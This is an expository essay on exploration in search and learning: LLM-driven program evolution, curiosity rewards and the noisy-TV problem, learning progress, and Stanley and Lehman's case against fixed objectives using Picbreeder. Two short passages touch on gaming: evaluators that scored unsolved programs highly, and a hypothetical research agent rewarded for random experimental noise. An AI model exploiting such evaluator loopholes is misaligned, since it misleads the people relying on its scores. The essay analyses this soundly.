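FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, apply similar ideas to computer programs, using a language model instead of random mutation. In each round, the system puts earlier programs from an archive into a prompt, the model writes a new program, and a fixed evaluator runs and scores it. FunSearch divides its archive into islands, which are populations that evolve separately, and periodically clears the weakest islands and restarts them from the survivors (Smith, *The Little Scientist*, 2026). AlphaEvolve draws on both islands and MAP-Elites, although its developers published few details (*ThetaEvolve*, 2025). OpenEvolve, an open-source version, sorts the programs on each island into cells by features such as complexity, and replaces a program only with a higher-scoring one from the same cell.

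*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved the best known results on about a fifth of more than 50 open mathematical problems. This result shows that the whole system works, but not how much the archive contributed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, gives more direct evidence. It started with one simple agent and ran for 80 rounds. In each round, the system picked an agent from the archive, had it edit its own code, and tested the new agent on programming tasks. It kept every new agent that could still edit code, whatever its score. Agents with high scores or few offspring were more likely to be picked, but any agent in the archive could be. Zhang and colleagues compared this system with three restricted versions on two programming benchmarks.

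| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive, which Zhang and colleagues call the system "without open-ended exploration", hardly improved. It is a weak comparison because it had to build on its latest agent even when an earlier one was better. A version that always edits its best agent is a fairer comparison. The full system beat this second version by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, where 8 points means solving 19 of 50 tasks instead of 15. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues give only one result for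 each restricted version.

The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent supports their explanation, since two of its ancestors scored lower than their parents but still led to better agents. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, accounts for this by selecting agents partly on how productive their descendants are, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains.

### Whether the archive earns its place

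Later tests of program search have mostly gone against elaborate archives. *CodeEvolve* (2025) is an exception. It reports tests with parts of the system removed, which showed that the system needed MAP-Elites to beat AlphaEvolve's results. Letting islands exchange programs also helped, but too much exchange reduced diversity.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simple and complex methods improved mathematical bounds about equally well when they searched the same space, and that widening the space helped all of them. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes how good the simple methods are, reporting that they did not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, another archive-based system, in any domain. It recommends a different method, which is also simple.

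In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested which components of OpenEvolve matter. They started with a baseline that always asks the model to modify the best program so far, then added OpenEvolve's components step by step. They also built a second series of designs based on tree search. They tested 30 designs on 12 pairings of a model with a mathematical problem, giving every design the same number of model calls. Choosing parents from a larger set of top programs never gave a significant gain by itself.

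The highest-ranked design chose the best program as the parent 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picked one at random from the whole history. It seemed to beat the baseline (p = 0.023), but not after a correction for the number of designs tested (p = 0.68). The complete OpenEvolve recipe came last. The results weakly suggest that occasionally going back to discarded programs is useful, but they don't support managing them in a grid. Gupta and colleagues used models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and stronger models might make better use of an archive.

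Counting model calls also doesn't account for the text that archived programs add to every prompt. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, instead gave each method 600,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, for each of 40 programming-contest problems. One method made a series of short attempts, each starting from the problem statement and revising one program in response to test results. It averaged 1,560 points. A method that wrote many programs without revising any averaged 1,426, and the researchers' adaptation of ShinkaEvolve averaged 1,402.

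Because its prompts were longer, the ShinkaEvolve adaptation had enough tokens to test only 27 programs per problem, half as many as the plain revision method. This does not explain the whole gap in scores, since with twice the tokens it still scored 108 points less than another revision method did on the original budget. Frequent fresh starts may supply variety using fewer tokens than an archive does. Xu and colleagues found no clear gain from starting later attempts with the best program so far.

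Revision doesn't always help either. Smith studied agents that searched for patterns in DNA, and seven of ten versions that revised their work in a loop failed to beat independent samples from the same model. That experiment covered only one problem, and Smith still favours populations with an outside evaluator. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that evolutionary runs often redo work they have already discarded. On mathematical problems, using ordinary methods to tune the numerical settings in one intermediate program was often enough to match the run's final score.

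Short tests may underrate methods that keep weaker candidates. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a system whose agents can keep developing candidates that are worse than the overall best. On four long software tasks, the system was behind its strongest rival after 175 million tokens but ahead on all four after 700 million. The larger budget is more than a thousand times the one in Xu and colleagues' main comparison. Each result came from a single run, and the system differed from its rivals in other ways, so its success can't be attributed solely to keeping weaker candidates.

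### Many candidates, one idea

A search can also produce varied candidates that all rest on the same idea. Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, call such an idea a principle. In drug design, a principle might be a core structure that stays the same while the parts attached to it change. They examined 161 runs that involved designing molecules, speeding up programs for graphics processors, or choosing monitoring points in a network. About 55 per cent of the runs narrowed to a few principles, stopped improving with at least 30 per cent of the budget left, and remained well short of a known better solution. Another 23 per cent showed weaker signs of the same problem.

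In the graphics-processor runs, nearly all of the ten fastest programs ended up using the same method of computation, although with three of the four main models their source code still differed considerably. New methods often first appeared in a slow version, and the search then developed them little further. This looks like deception, since a better method can score badly until it is developed, but Ran and colleagues showed only a correlation between slow first versions and later neglect.

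Adding variety helped little. Ran and colleagues tried more random output, a second model and web search, among other changes, but 74 per cent of 65 molecule runs still showed signs of collapse. Some models did better when told a better principle partway through. The average best score rose from 4.00 to 4.70 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, but GPT-5.4 did not improve.

An archive with a cell for each principle would stop one principle from crowding out the rest. But as Ran and colleagues point out, an archive protects only the niches that its features define and that the search has already reached. One method they tested kept a wide range of core structures among its best molecules, yet in one run 90 per cent of the last 1,000 attempts used a single strategy, building large rings. A grid based on core structures would not have detected this, just as a grid based on the first bit fails in the trap.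 Narrowing can also be harmless. On a small network where they could find the best answer by checking every possibility, the searches narrowed but still came within about 5 per cent of it on average.

### A fixed test without a fixed path

Most of these systems fix both the evaluator and the rule for choosing parents. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine can't rewrite the rules of its own archive. In AgentDiscover, released in October 2026, Farahbakhsh and colleagues keep the evaluator fixed but let a coding agent run the search. The agent plans, runs its own experiments and looks up earlier attempts in a database. MAP-Elites is reduced to an optional query that returns the best candidate under each idea. Agents used it in three of the eight sessions the researchers examined.

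One task Farahbakhsh and colleagues used was to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. With $100 of model use, AgentDiscover got it down to 960 cycles, compared with 1,098 for the best rival, EvoX. CORAL, which also lets agents run the search, got it down to 1,148, so giving agents control is not enough to match AgentDiscover's result. Farahbakhsh and colleagues credit the advantage over CORAL to better management of what the agent has to read. When an agent stalls, it ends its session, and a new agent starts with the same database but without the old reasoning. The main comparisons used single runs, but the researchers repeated nine tasks, and AgentDiscover had the best average on all of them.

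A search can be judged by a fixed final test and still pass through lower-scoring solutions along the way. In the trap, climbing and MAP-Elites use the same score to pick the best string, but only climbing requires every step to raise that score. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AgentDiscover all keep the test fixed and relax this requirement to different degrees, while POET also lets the tests change.

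AgentDiscover works only where a program can score each candidate, and the score still has to measure the right thing. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier work gave high scores to programs that had not solved the task. On a signal-processing problem, AgentDiscover scored 0.926 with the original evaluator and 0.795 after they closed the loophole.

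## Curiosity rewards and the noisy-TV problem

In many tasks, such as opening the 40-switch combination lock, the score stays at zero until the whole task is complete. This is a common problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. If the agent never earns a reward, it can't learn which actions to repeat.

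If the first reward requires ten correct moves in a row, with four possible moves each time, random play will reach it about once in a million attempts, since 4^10 is 1,048,576. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player collects keys and treasure from rooms full of traps, has the same problem. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

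Researchers often respond by adding an intrinsic reward, which the agent gives itself for exploring. The idea comes from developmental psychology, where intrinsic motivation explains spontaneous exploration, as Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, point out. At each step t, the agent tries to maximize the sum of two rewards:

rₜ = eₜ + β × iₜ

Here e is the task reward, i is the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much weight exploration gets. The agent can still learn from i while e stays at zero.

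The simplest intrinsic reward depends on how often the agent has visited a state, for example i = 1/√n after n visits. The reward for the hundredth visit is then a tenth of the reward for the first. Like novelty search, this favours the unfamiliar, but the agent is rewarded at every step instead of being scored as a finished candidate. Counting fails when the agent sees the world through a camera or a game screen, because it rarely sees exactly the same picture twice, so almost every count is one.

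### Rewarding prediction error

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, replaced counting with prediction. Their program turns each screen s into a list of numbers φ(s), called features. A model then uses the current features and the agent's action to predict the next features, φ̂(sₜ₊₁). The intrinsic reward is the size of the error:

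iₜ = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The double bars mean the length of the difference between the two lists, and η is a constant that sets the scale. As the agent revisits a place, the model's predictions improve and the reward shrinks, so the agent gets more reward by going somewhere else.

A curiosity reward depends on which features the agent tries to predict. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. A model that tries to predict every pixel will keep getting the leaves wrong, and the agent will keep watching them. They therefore trained a separate network to predict, from two successive screens, which action the agent took in between. Encoding the leaves would not improve that prediction, so the network has little reason to do it.

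Pathak and colleagues mainly tested their agents in a maze of nine rooms, where an agent earned a single point for reaching a goal. When the shortest route took about 350 steps, neither an agent without curiosity nor one that predicted pixels ever reached the goal. The agent with learned features achieved a perfect score in two of three runs. In a maze with a shorter route, the researchers replaced 40 per cent of the picture with white noise. The agent with learned features still achieved a perfect score, while the one that predicted pixels struggled.

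In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues removed the task reward in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. Curious agents outscored random play in 70 or 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how the agents encoded what they observed. The researchers suggest that this is partly because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next and place rewards along the way. Nobody has arranged scientific questions like this, so curiosity may be a poorer guide to them.

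Curiosity rewards also work only if the agent can reach something unfamiliar. Pathak and colleagues' agent learned to cross about 30 per cent of the first level of Super Mario Bros. without any reward from the game, but it could not get past a pit that required a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. Since the agent never saw the far side, it received no signal that there was anything to explore there.

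### A television in the maze

Prediction error can be high for reasons other than inexperience. Static on a television screen stays unpredictable however long an agent watches it, so an agent rewarded for prediction error may keep watching. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. It was mostly a thought experiment until Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze.

Burda and colleagues used a maze with nine rooms and started the agent in the room furthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or stand still, and it earned one point for reaching the goal. Agents with only this task reward never found the goal. Agents with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both feature types they tested,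 although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

One of those types was Pathak and colleagues' learned features, which had coped with white noise. The results probably differed because the agent now had the remote control. A change of channel reveals which action the agent took, so training a network to guess the action encourages it to encode the television.

A small example shows why the trap works. Suppose an agent can either study a learnable pattern, whose prediction error halves with each visit, or toss a fair coin scored as 0 or 1. The best prediction for the coin is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 on every toss, so the squared error is always 0.25.

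| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the pattern | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Error on the coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fall in error on the pattern | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Fall in error on the coin | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is the error itself, the coin gives more reward than the pattern from the fourth visit on. Over 100 visits, the coin gives a total of 25 and the pattern just under 2. If the reward is the fall in error, which researchers call learning progress, the coin gives no reward. The pattern gives almost 1 in total, because the falls add up to the first error minus the last. Learning progress therefore limits the total reward an agent can get from any one source, and the agent has to move on when it has nothing left to learn there.

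### Learning progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction error in 1990 and switched to rewarding improvement in prediction in 1991 because of the problem with noise. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) extends the idea to data compression. The agent stores everything it has observed and earns a reward for each bit it saves by finding a shorter description. Discovering the law of gravity, for example, saves many bits because a short formula can replace much of the detail in records of falling objects. The agent earns nothing for watching a dark room, whose description is already as short as it can be, or static, which has no description shorter than the data.

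Measuring progress is harder than the coin example suggests. If an agent predicts 3.5 for every roll of a die, a six gives a squared error of 6.25 and a three gives 0.25. A six followed by a three therefore looks like a large improvement, though the agent has learned nothing. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) reduce this effect by averaging the error over about 25 predictions and comparing that average with the one from 15 predictions earlier.

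Oudeyer and colleagues also found that a robot rewarded for reducing its error could get the reward without learning anything. Suppose its average error is 0.8 when it tries to grip objects and 0.2 when it tracks a light. Switching from gripping to tracking reduces the error by 0.6, which may be more than the robot could gain by getting better at either. The robot would learn to keep switching. Their program therefore divides situations into regions and compares errors only within a region. In a test on a baby's play mat, a physical robot running the program started with easy situations, moved on to harder ones and avoided those where it could learn nothing.

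This reward is negative when the error rises, which can drive an agent away from an activity whose rules have just changed and where it has more to learn. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the size of the change should count, whether the error rises or falls. Averaging then matters even more, because otherwise every swing in the error on the die would count as progress.

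A more basic limit is that progress depends on the learner. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of π. A short program can generate them, but they look random to anyone predicting the next digit from the last few. An agent that can only learn to predict this way will make no progress on π, just as it makes none on the coin. An agent that makes no progress may therefore be facing either noise or a regularity that its current methods can't find.

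### Information gain and estimates of noise

Information gain measures how far an observation D changes an agent's beliefs. If θ stands for the possible settings of the agent's model, the gain in bits is:

gain = Σ p(θ | D) × log₂[p(θ | D) / p(θ)]

Here p(θ) is the probability of a setting before the observation and p(θ | D) is its probability afterwards. The sum runs over all settings and becomes an integral if they vary continuously. An agent that already knows a coin is fair gains no information from tossing it. An agent that starts out considering every bias equally likely learns about the bias as it tosses the coin. It gains about 0.28 bits from the first toss and, if the coin is fair, can expect to gain about 0.007 bits from the hundredth.

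This is the most principled remedy, but it requires a probability for every possible setting of the model. A neural network can have millions of adjustable numbers, so researchers have to use approximations, which take a lot of computation and are hard to apply to images. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) simulated mazes in which some blocks changed colour at random at every step. An approximation of information gain was more resilient to these blocks than prediction error.

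*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes another approach, which subtracts an estimate of each outcome's noise from the prediction error. For the coin, the estimated noise is 0.25, which leaves a reward of zero. In a grid world where one action switched on a noisy television, an agent using this method explored almost as well as it did without the television. An agent rewarded for prediction error alone visited far fewer states.

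The agent can't subtract noise until it has learned how much there is. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured this delay with images of handwritten digits. One image was always followed by itself and another by a random digit. The subtraction method took about 400 steps to stop rewarding both, compared with about 150 for a version of learning progress. Until then, it gave larger rewards for the random digits. The digits of π are also a problem for this method, because a model that can't find the rule behind them will treat them as noise.

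### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid random outcomes by giving the agent a different prediction problem. A target network, whose connections are set at random and never change, turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x). A predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce those numbers from the screens the agent has seen. The intrinsic reward is the predictor's error:

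i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The same screen always produces the same f(x), so the predictor can learn it. The predictor's error is low on screens like those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones. The agent no longer has to predict what its actions will lead to, so an outcome earns no extra reward for being random.

Burda and colleagues compared random network distillation with prediction error on Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so an agent at a doorway couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the next room. The agent rewarded for prediction error ended up going back and forth between two rooms, an unplanned case of the noisy-TV problem. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with only the task reward and 8,152 for random network distillation. The average human score was 4,753.

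OpenAI's article *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* called random network distillation "immune to the noisy-TV problem". This is true for a coin flip, which has only two outcomes to learn, but a television can keep showing new pictures. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent that could watch a noisy television anywhere in a maze received the highest intrinsic reward for watching it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that an agent using random network distillation spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as a goal-directed agent did. However, the television did only moderate harm, reducing success by about 11 per cent for random network distillation and 8 per cent for the goal-directed agent.

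### Montezuma's Revenge and Go-Explore

For several years, researchers used the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as their main test of exploration. An early deep-learning agent that did well on many other games scored nothing on it. In 2016, an agent given a bonus based on estimated visit counts explored 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, with a best score of 6,600. In 2018, the best run with random network distillation scored 17,500, visiting all 24 rooms and completing the level once.

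Burda and colleagues explain why the agent so rarely finished. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. Two doors block the way to the last room, so the player has to save two keys for them instead of opening other doors that are easier to find and give points immediately. The game's score is deceptive because using the keys early raises it but blocks the way to the last room. The curiosity reward was too small to make saving the keys worthwhile.

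A month later, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) announced Go-Explore in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the different kinds of state it has reached, returns to one of them, explores from there and adds any new states it finds. An intrinsic reward fades as places become familiar, so an agent that relies on one may abandon a promising side route after a few visits. Go-Explore can return to that route because it stays in the archive, much as MAP-Elites keeps low-scoring candidates.

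The easiest way for Go-Explore to return to a state is to reload a saved game. Outside a simulator, the agent has to return through its own actions, which may be slow or impossible. The method also needs a rule for deciding when two states are the same. If that rule depends on what a television screen shows, static can fill the archive with useless entries.

The game is no longer an open challenge. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021) already lists superhuman results in its history of the game. Researchers now use it partly to compare how quickly methods learn. Hou and colleagues report that their agent earned substantial scores within 20 million steps, while the rival methods needed more than 40 million to reach similar scores.

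### A comparison with and without noise

Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. Hou and colleagues' method uses two networks to do so. One predicts the next observation, and the other estimates how large the error would have been before the latest round of training. The intrinsic reward is:

i = g(o, a) − log(current squared error)

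Here g(o, a) is the estimated logarithm of the earlier error after observation o and action a. The earlier network could instead have been saved and run again, but a single such comparison can be negative even when the agent has learned something. Estimating the average error avoids this. The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

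One of their tests used a simulated car in a valley. They divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned random readings. Some agents were rewarded for disagreement among several models. With this method, the reward for watching coin flips can disappear in the long run, because all the models come to predict 0.5.

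| Intrinsic reward | Regions visited without noise | Regions visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error with learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learned features were among the best methods without noise but did worst when noise was added. The agent could set off this noise itself, as with the television in the maze. Learning progress lost the least to noise, but it was well behind two of the other methods without it. Its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because each figure averages only five runs and the results for learning progress varied widely. In a three-room maze, learning progress led in both noisy versions, while another method did slightly better in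 the one without noise. The evidence favours learning progress in environments where an agent can set off noise, but not in all environments.

### Curiosity rewards for language models

Developers often train language models on problems with checkable answers and reward them only when the final answer is correct. This creates the same difficulty as in Montezuma's Revenge. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review of these methods, explains that a model must come across a rare, coherent series of steps before it can start to learn. The model explores mostly by choosing words partly at random.

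Rewarding accuracy alone can also reduce exploration over time. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that performance may then level off or decline. Its remedy is a bonus for entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. The bonus shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

*Count Counts* (2025) returns to visit counts, estimating them with a network that learns to predict coin tosses. Each time the model produces a piece of reasoning, the program tosses a coin worth +1 or −1 and trains the network to predict the result. The best prediction is the average of the tosses so far. After n visits, the expected square of that average is 1/n, so the network's output can be used to estimate n. Because similar reasoning produces similar outputs, the network can also estimate counts for text it has never seen. The method outperformed strong alternatives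 on difficult reasoning tests.

*CDE* (2025) instead rewards perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds its own answer, and uncertainty in the estimate of expected reward. Rewarding perplexity invites the noisy-TV problem, because a string of random words is extremely improbable. A reward for correct answers limits this problem, since nonsense rarely ends in the right answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) lacks this protection because the model generates all its own rewards. It also rewards improbable steps, but includes a penalty to stop a few very unlikely tokens from dominating the reward.

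### Whether people follow learning progress

Experiments on people give mixed support to the idea that learning progress drives curiosity. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, let people choose freely among learning activities and found evidence that they keep track of how fast they are improving. Poli, Meyer and Mars, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, let participants explore environments with noisy but learnable sequences. Participants were more likely to stay in an environment when they were making more progress there. Both the progress they expected and how new an environment looked affected where they chose to go next.

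In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, participants who hoped to find a better reward kept returning to a part of the environment where outcomes were random. The attraction weakened when they had less hope of a better reward, but it persisted even when there was none to find. Novelty explained their behaviour better than information gain or surprise did. *Novelty is not surprise* also found that novelty explained behaviour better than surprise in a task with a hidden goal. It adds that seeking uncertainty might make more sense if participants had to draw an accurate map rather than find a goal.

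The difference in tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Ten et al. and Poli et al. studied people who were free to choose what to learn, whereas the novelty experiments gave people something to find. Scientific research often combines the two, so these results don't show which drive guides scientists, but they do suggest that people, too, can be drawn to noise.

### New results that teach nothing

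A research agent rewarded for unexpected results could, as in the noisy-TV problem, keep collecting rewards for random variation in its own experiments. Suppose it trains small models and tests each on 50 questions, and every model has a true accuracy of 50 per cent. The scores would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The agent can keep producing scores that nobody predicted, and even models that seem to break records, without learning how to build a better one. If it were rewarded for learning progress instead, it would stop getting rewards from these experiments once it knew the average score and the usual spread.

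A reward based on recent progress would also fall to zero for a hard problem if years of work had not reduced any measurable error. As with π, the agent's record would look the same whether the problem had no answer or needed a method not yet invented. The reward would favour problems on which current methods can already make progress.

Rewarding learning progress can also mean rewarding trivial results. An agent memorizing a telephone directory would make steady progress, because each entry it learned would reduce its prediction error. The entries are not noise, so filtering out noise would not stop the agent, and someone would have to decide that the directory was not worth learning.

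## Whether great discoveries were planned

Stanley and Lehman believe that objectives mislead people in much the same way as they misled the robots in the mazes. In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they apply the argument to inventions, science funding and even careers. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Inventing something is a search through everything people could make, and an ambitious goal lies several stepping stones away.
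2. Those stepping stones rarely resemble the goal.
3. People who judge each step by its closeness to the goal will therefore reject the steps they need.
4. So the best way to achieve great things is to collect interesting stepping stones without deciding in advance where they should lead.

Most of Stanley and Lehman's examples come from the history of technology. The first computers used vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for other purposes. The magnetron, a tube that generates microwaves, powered radar sets before anyone thought of a microwave oven. In 1946 Percy Spencer noticed that one had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. The Wright brothers needed an engine, but nobody had invented engines with aeroplanes in mind. They generalize: "Almost no prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind." But Stanley and Lehman think objectives work well for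 goals that are only one stepping stone away.

The generalization may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The Wright brothers knew they needed an engine because they had set out to fly. The engineers who put magnetrons into radar sets also had an objective, which was to detect aircraft. Any invention has many prerequisites, and most of them will be older than the idea of the invention, whether or not somebody planned the final steps. A computer, for example, depends on glass, electricity and arithmetic. The examples support the narrower claim that no single objective would have produced all the parts. Stanley and Lehman partly accept this, because they allow individuals to have objectives as long as the whole community doesn't share one.

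### Breeding pictures without a target

Their main experimental evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time. A user picked one or more as parents, and the program varied them to make the next 15. Users could also publish their pictures and continue evolving each other's, as Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe in *Picbreeder*. In seven years, over 1,000 users bred almost 10,000 pictures, according to Stanley in *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

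A small neural network draws each picture. It takes the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and returns the brightness at that point. NEAT, the algorithm from the maze experiments, evolves these networks. One lineage produced a picture of a skull after 74 generations. Its earlier pictures included shapes that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The users who chose those shapes liked them and weren't trying to make a skull.

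Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether NEAT could find such pictures again if they became the objective. They chose six pictures and replaced the human user with a score that measured resemblance by comparing the brightness of each pixel and the change between neighbouring pixels. They ran NEAT 20 times for each picture, for up to 30,000 generations of 150 candidates.

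| Picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs | Connections in the original network | Average connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

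The users who found the skull had gone through about 1,100 pictures, counting 15 per generation. The 20 failed runs went through 90 million.

To check that their score could guide a search at all, Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simplest picture and left only five connection strengths to adjust, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They argue that a better measure of resemblance would make the search do worse, because the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye and a stricter score would penalize them more.

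The same algorithm had already produced all six pictures, but the two searches had different tasks. Picbreeder's users only had to find something they liked, while the automated runs had to find one particular picture. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that NEAT found the skull only once, and that evolving it again from scratch is "virtually impossible" even for a person. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a search without a target would find the skull more often than the automated runs did. They respond that researchers should judge a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things. That standard is sensible for a website of pictures, but less useful when a patient needs a treatment for a particular disease.

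### Reaching the same picture by another route

Other methods have done better with the same kind of target. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that quality diversity helps and that gradient descent works well. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly makes small changes to all the connections in the direction that reduces the error. Kumar, Clune and colleagues used it in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) to reproduce the skull almost perfectly. Resemblance to the target was therefore a good enough guide for gradient descent, though not for another method.

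Two conditions limit this result. Kumar and colleagues first had to rearrange the evolved network into regular layers because training failed on its original structure. Training also requires the correct value for every pixel, so somebody must already have the finished picture, and a scientist looking for an unknown treatment has no equivalent.

Kumar and colleagues accept that training reached the target, but they are concerned with what it produced inside the network. They call a representation fractured if the network handles one idea with several separate mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. To compare the two skull networks, they varied one connection at a time. In the Picbreeder network, varying one connection opened and closed the mouth, and varying another made the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes distorted the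 picture and usually broke its symmetry.

They think the order of discovery explains the difference. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, so later networks inherited one mechanism that served both sides. The trained network was trained directly on the finished picture and learned each side separately. If this explanation is right, the route to a result affects what people can do with it afterwards, because a small change to a network with a single mechanism for symmetry can produce a new face.

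Woolley and Stanley's results give this some support. Their successful runs used NEAT, not gradient descent, yet produced networks with far more connections than the originals. However, people tend to choose symmetrical pictures, so human taste may explain some of the order in Picbreeder's networks. Kumar and colleagues examined only three pictures closely, call the domain a toy, and do not claim that Picbreeder's way of searching is superior. They suspect that large language models have the same flaw, but the evidence is indirect. For example, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, which could mean that it had learned a single way to add or just more special cases.

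Earle and colleagues tested whether removing the target is enough by having an AI model choose the pictures instead of people. The model often published dozens of slight variations on one form, such as a fox. On a measure of visual variety, its collections scored 0.614, compared with 0.681 for the human collection and 0.612 for one made by random selection. Giving the model 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.665, but 10 to 20 per cent of the resulting pictures were patterns that nobody could interpret. Their project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, also shows a skull that the model bred. Its network responds to small changes more smoothly than the trained network but less cleanly than the human-bred one.

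None of these AI runs had a target, so much of Picbreeder's success must have come from the people choosing images. An earlier experiment supports this. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013), novelty search guided by a person solved the robot mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone. The person could also briefly switch to pursuing the objective.

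### Discoveries chosen after the fact

Stanley and Lehman picked the historical examples because they were successes, a weakness the experiments do not have. Suppose 1,000 unplanned explorations lead to 10 great discoveries, and 50 planned projects lead to 5. Two thirds of the great discoveries would be unplanned, although a planned project would be ten times as likely to produce one. A history of invention would describe the 15 successes and leave out the 1,035 failures. A fair comparison would have to include those failures and the costs, since planned projects may be much more expensive.

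Collections of lucky discoveries also don't show how often such discoveries happen. In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2016) gathered 118 examples, starting from the papers of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who doubted that many of the stories were true. Yaqub needed only plausible examples because the aim was to classify them, not to measure their frequency. The classification depends on whether the researchers had a target and on what the discovery solved.

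| Type | Was there a target? | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | Yes | The original problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear had spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat when a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove |
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | Investigators of a mustard gas explosion noticed that soldiers' white blood cell counts were falling, which led to chemotherapy |
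| Bushian | No | An existing problem | Horace Wells saw a man on laughing gas injure his leg without pain, and began using the gas as an anaesthetic |
| Stephanian | No | A problem that came up later | Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask that cracked but held together, and later used the idea to make safety glass for cars |

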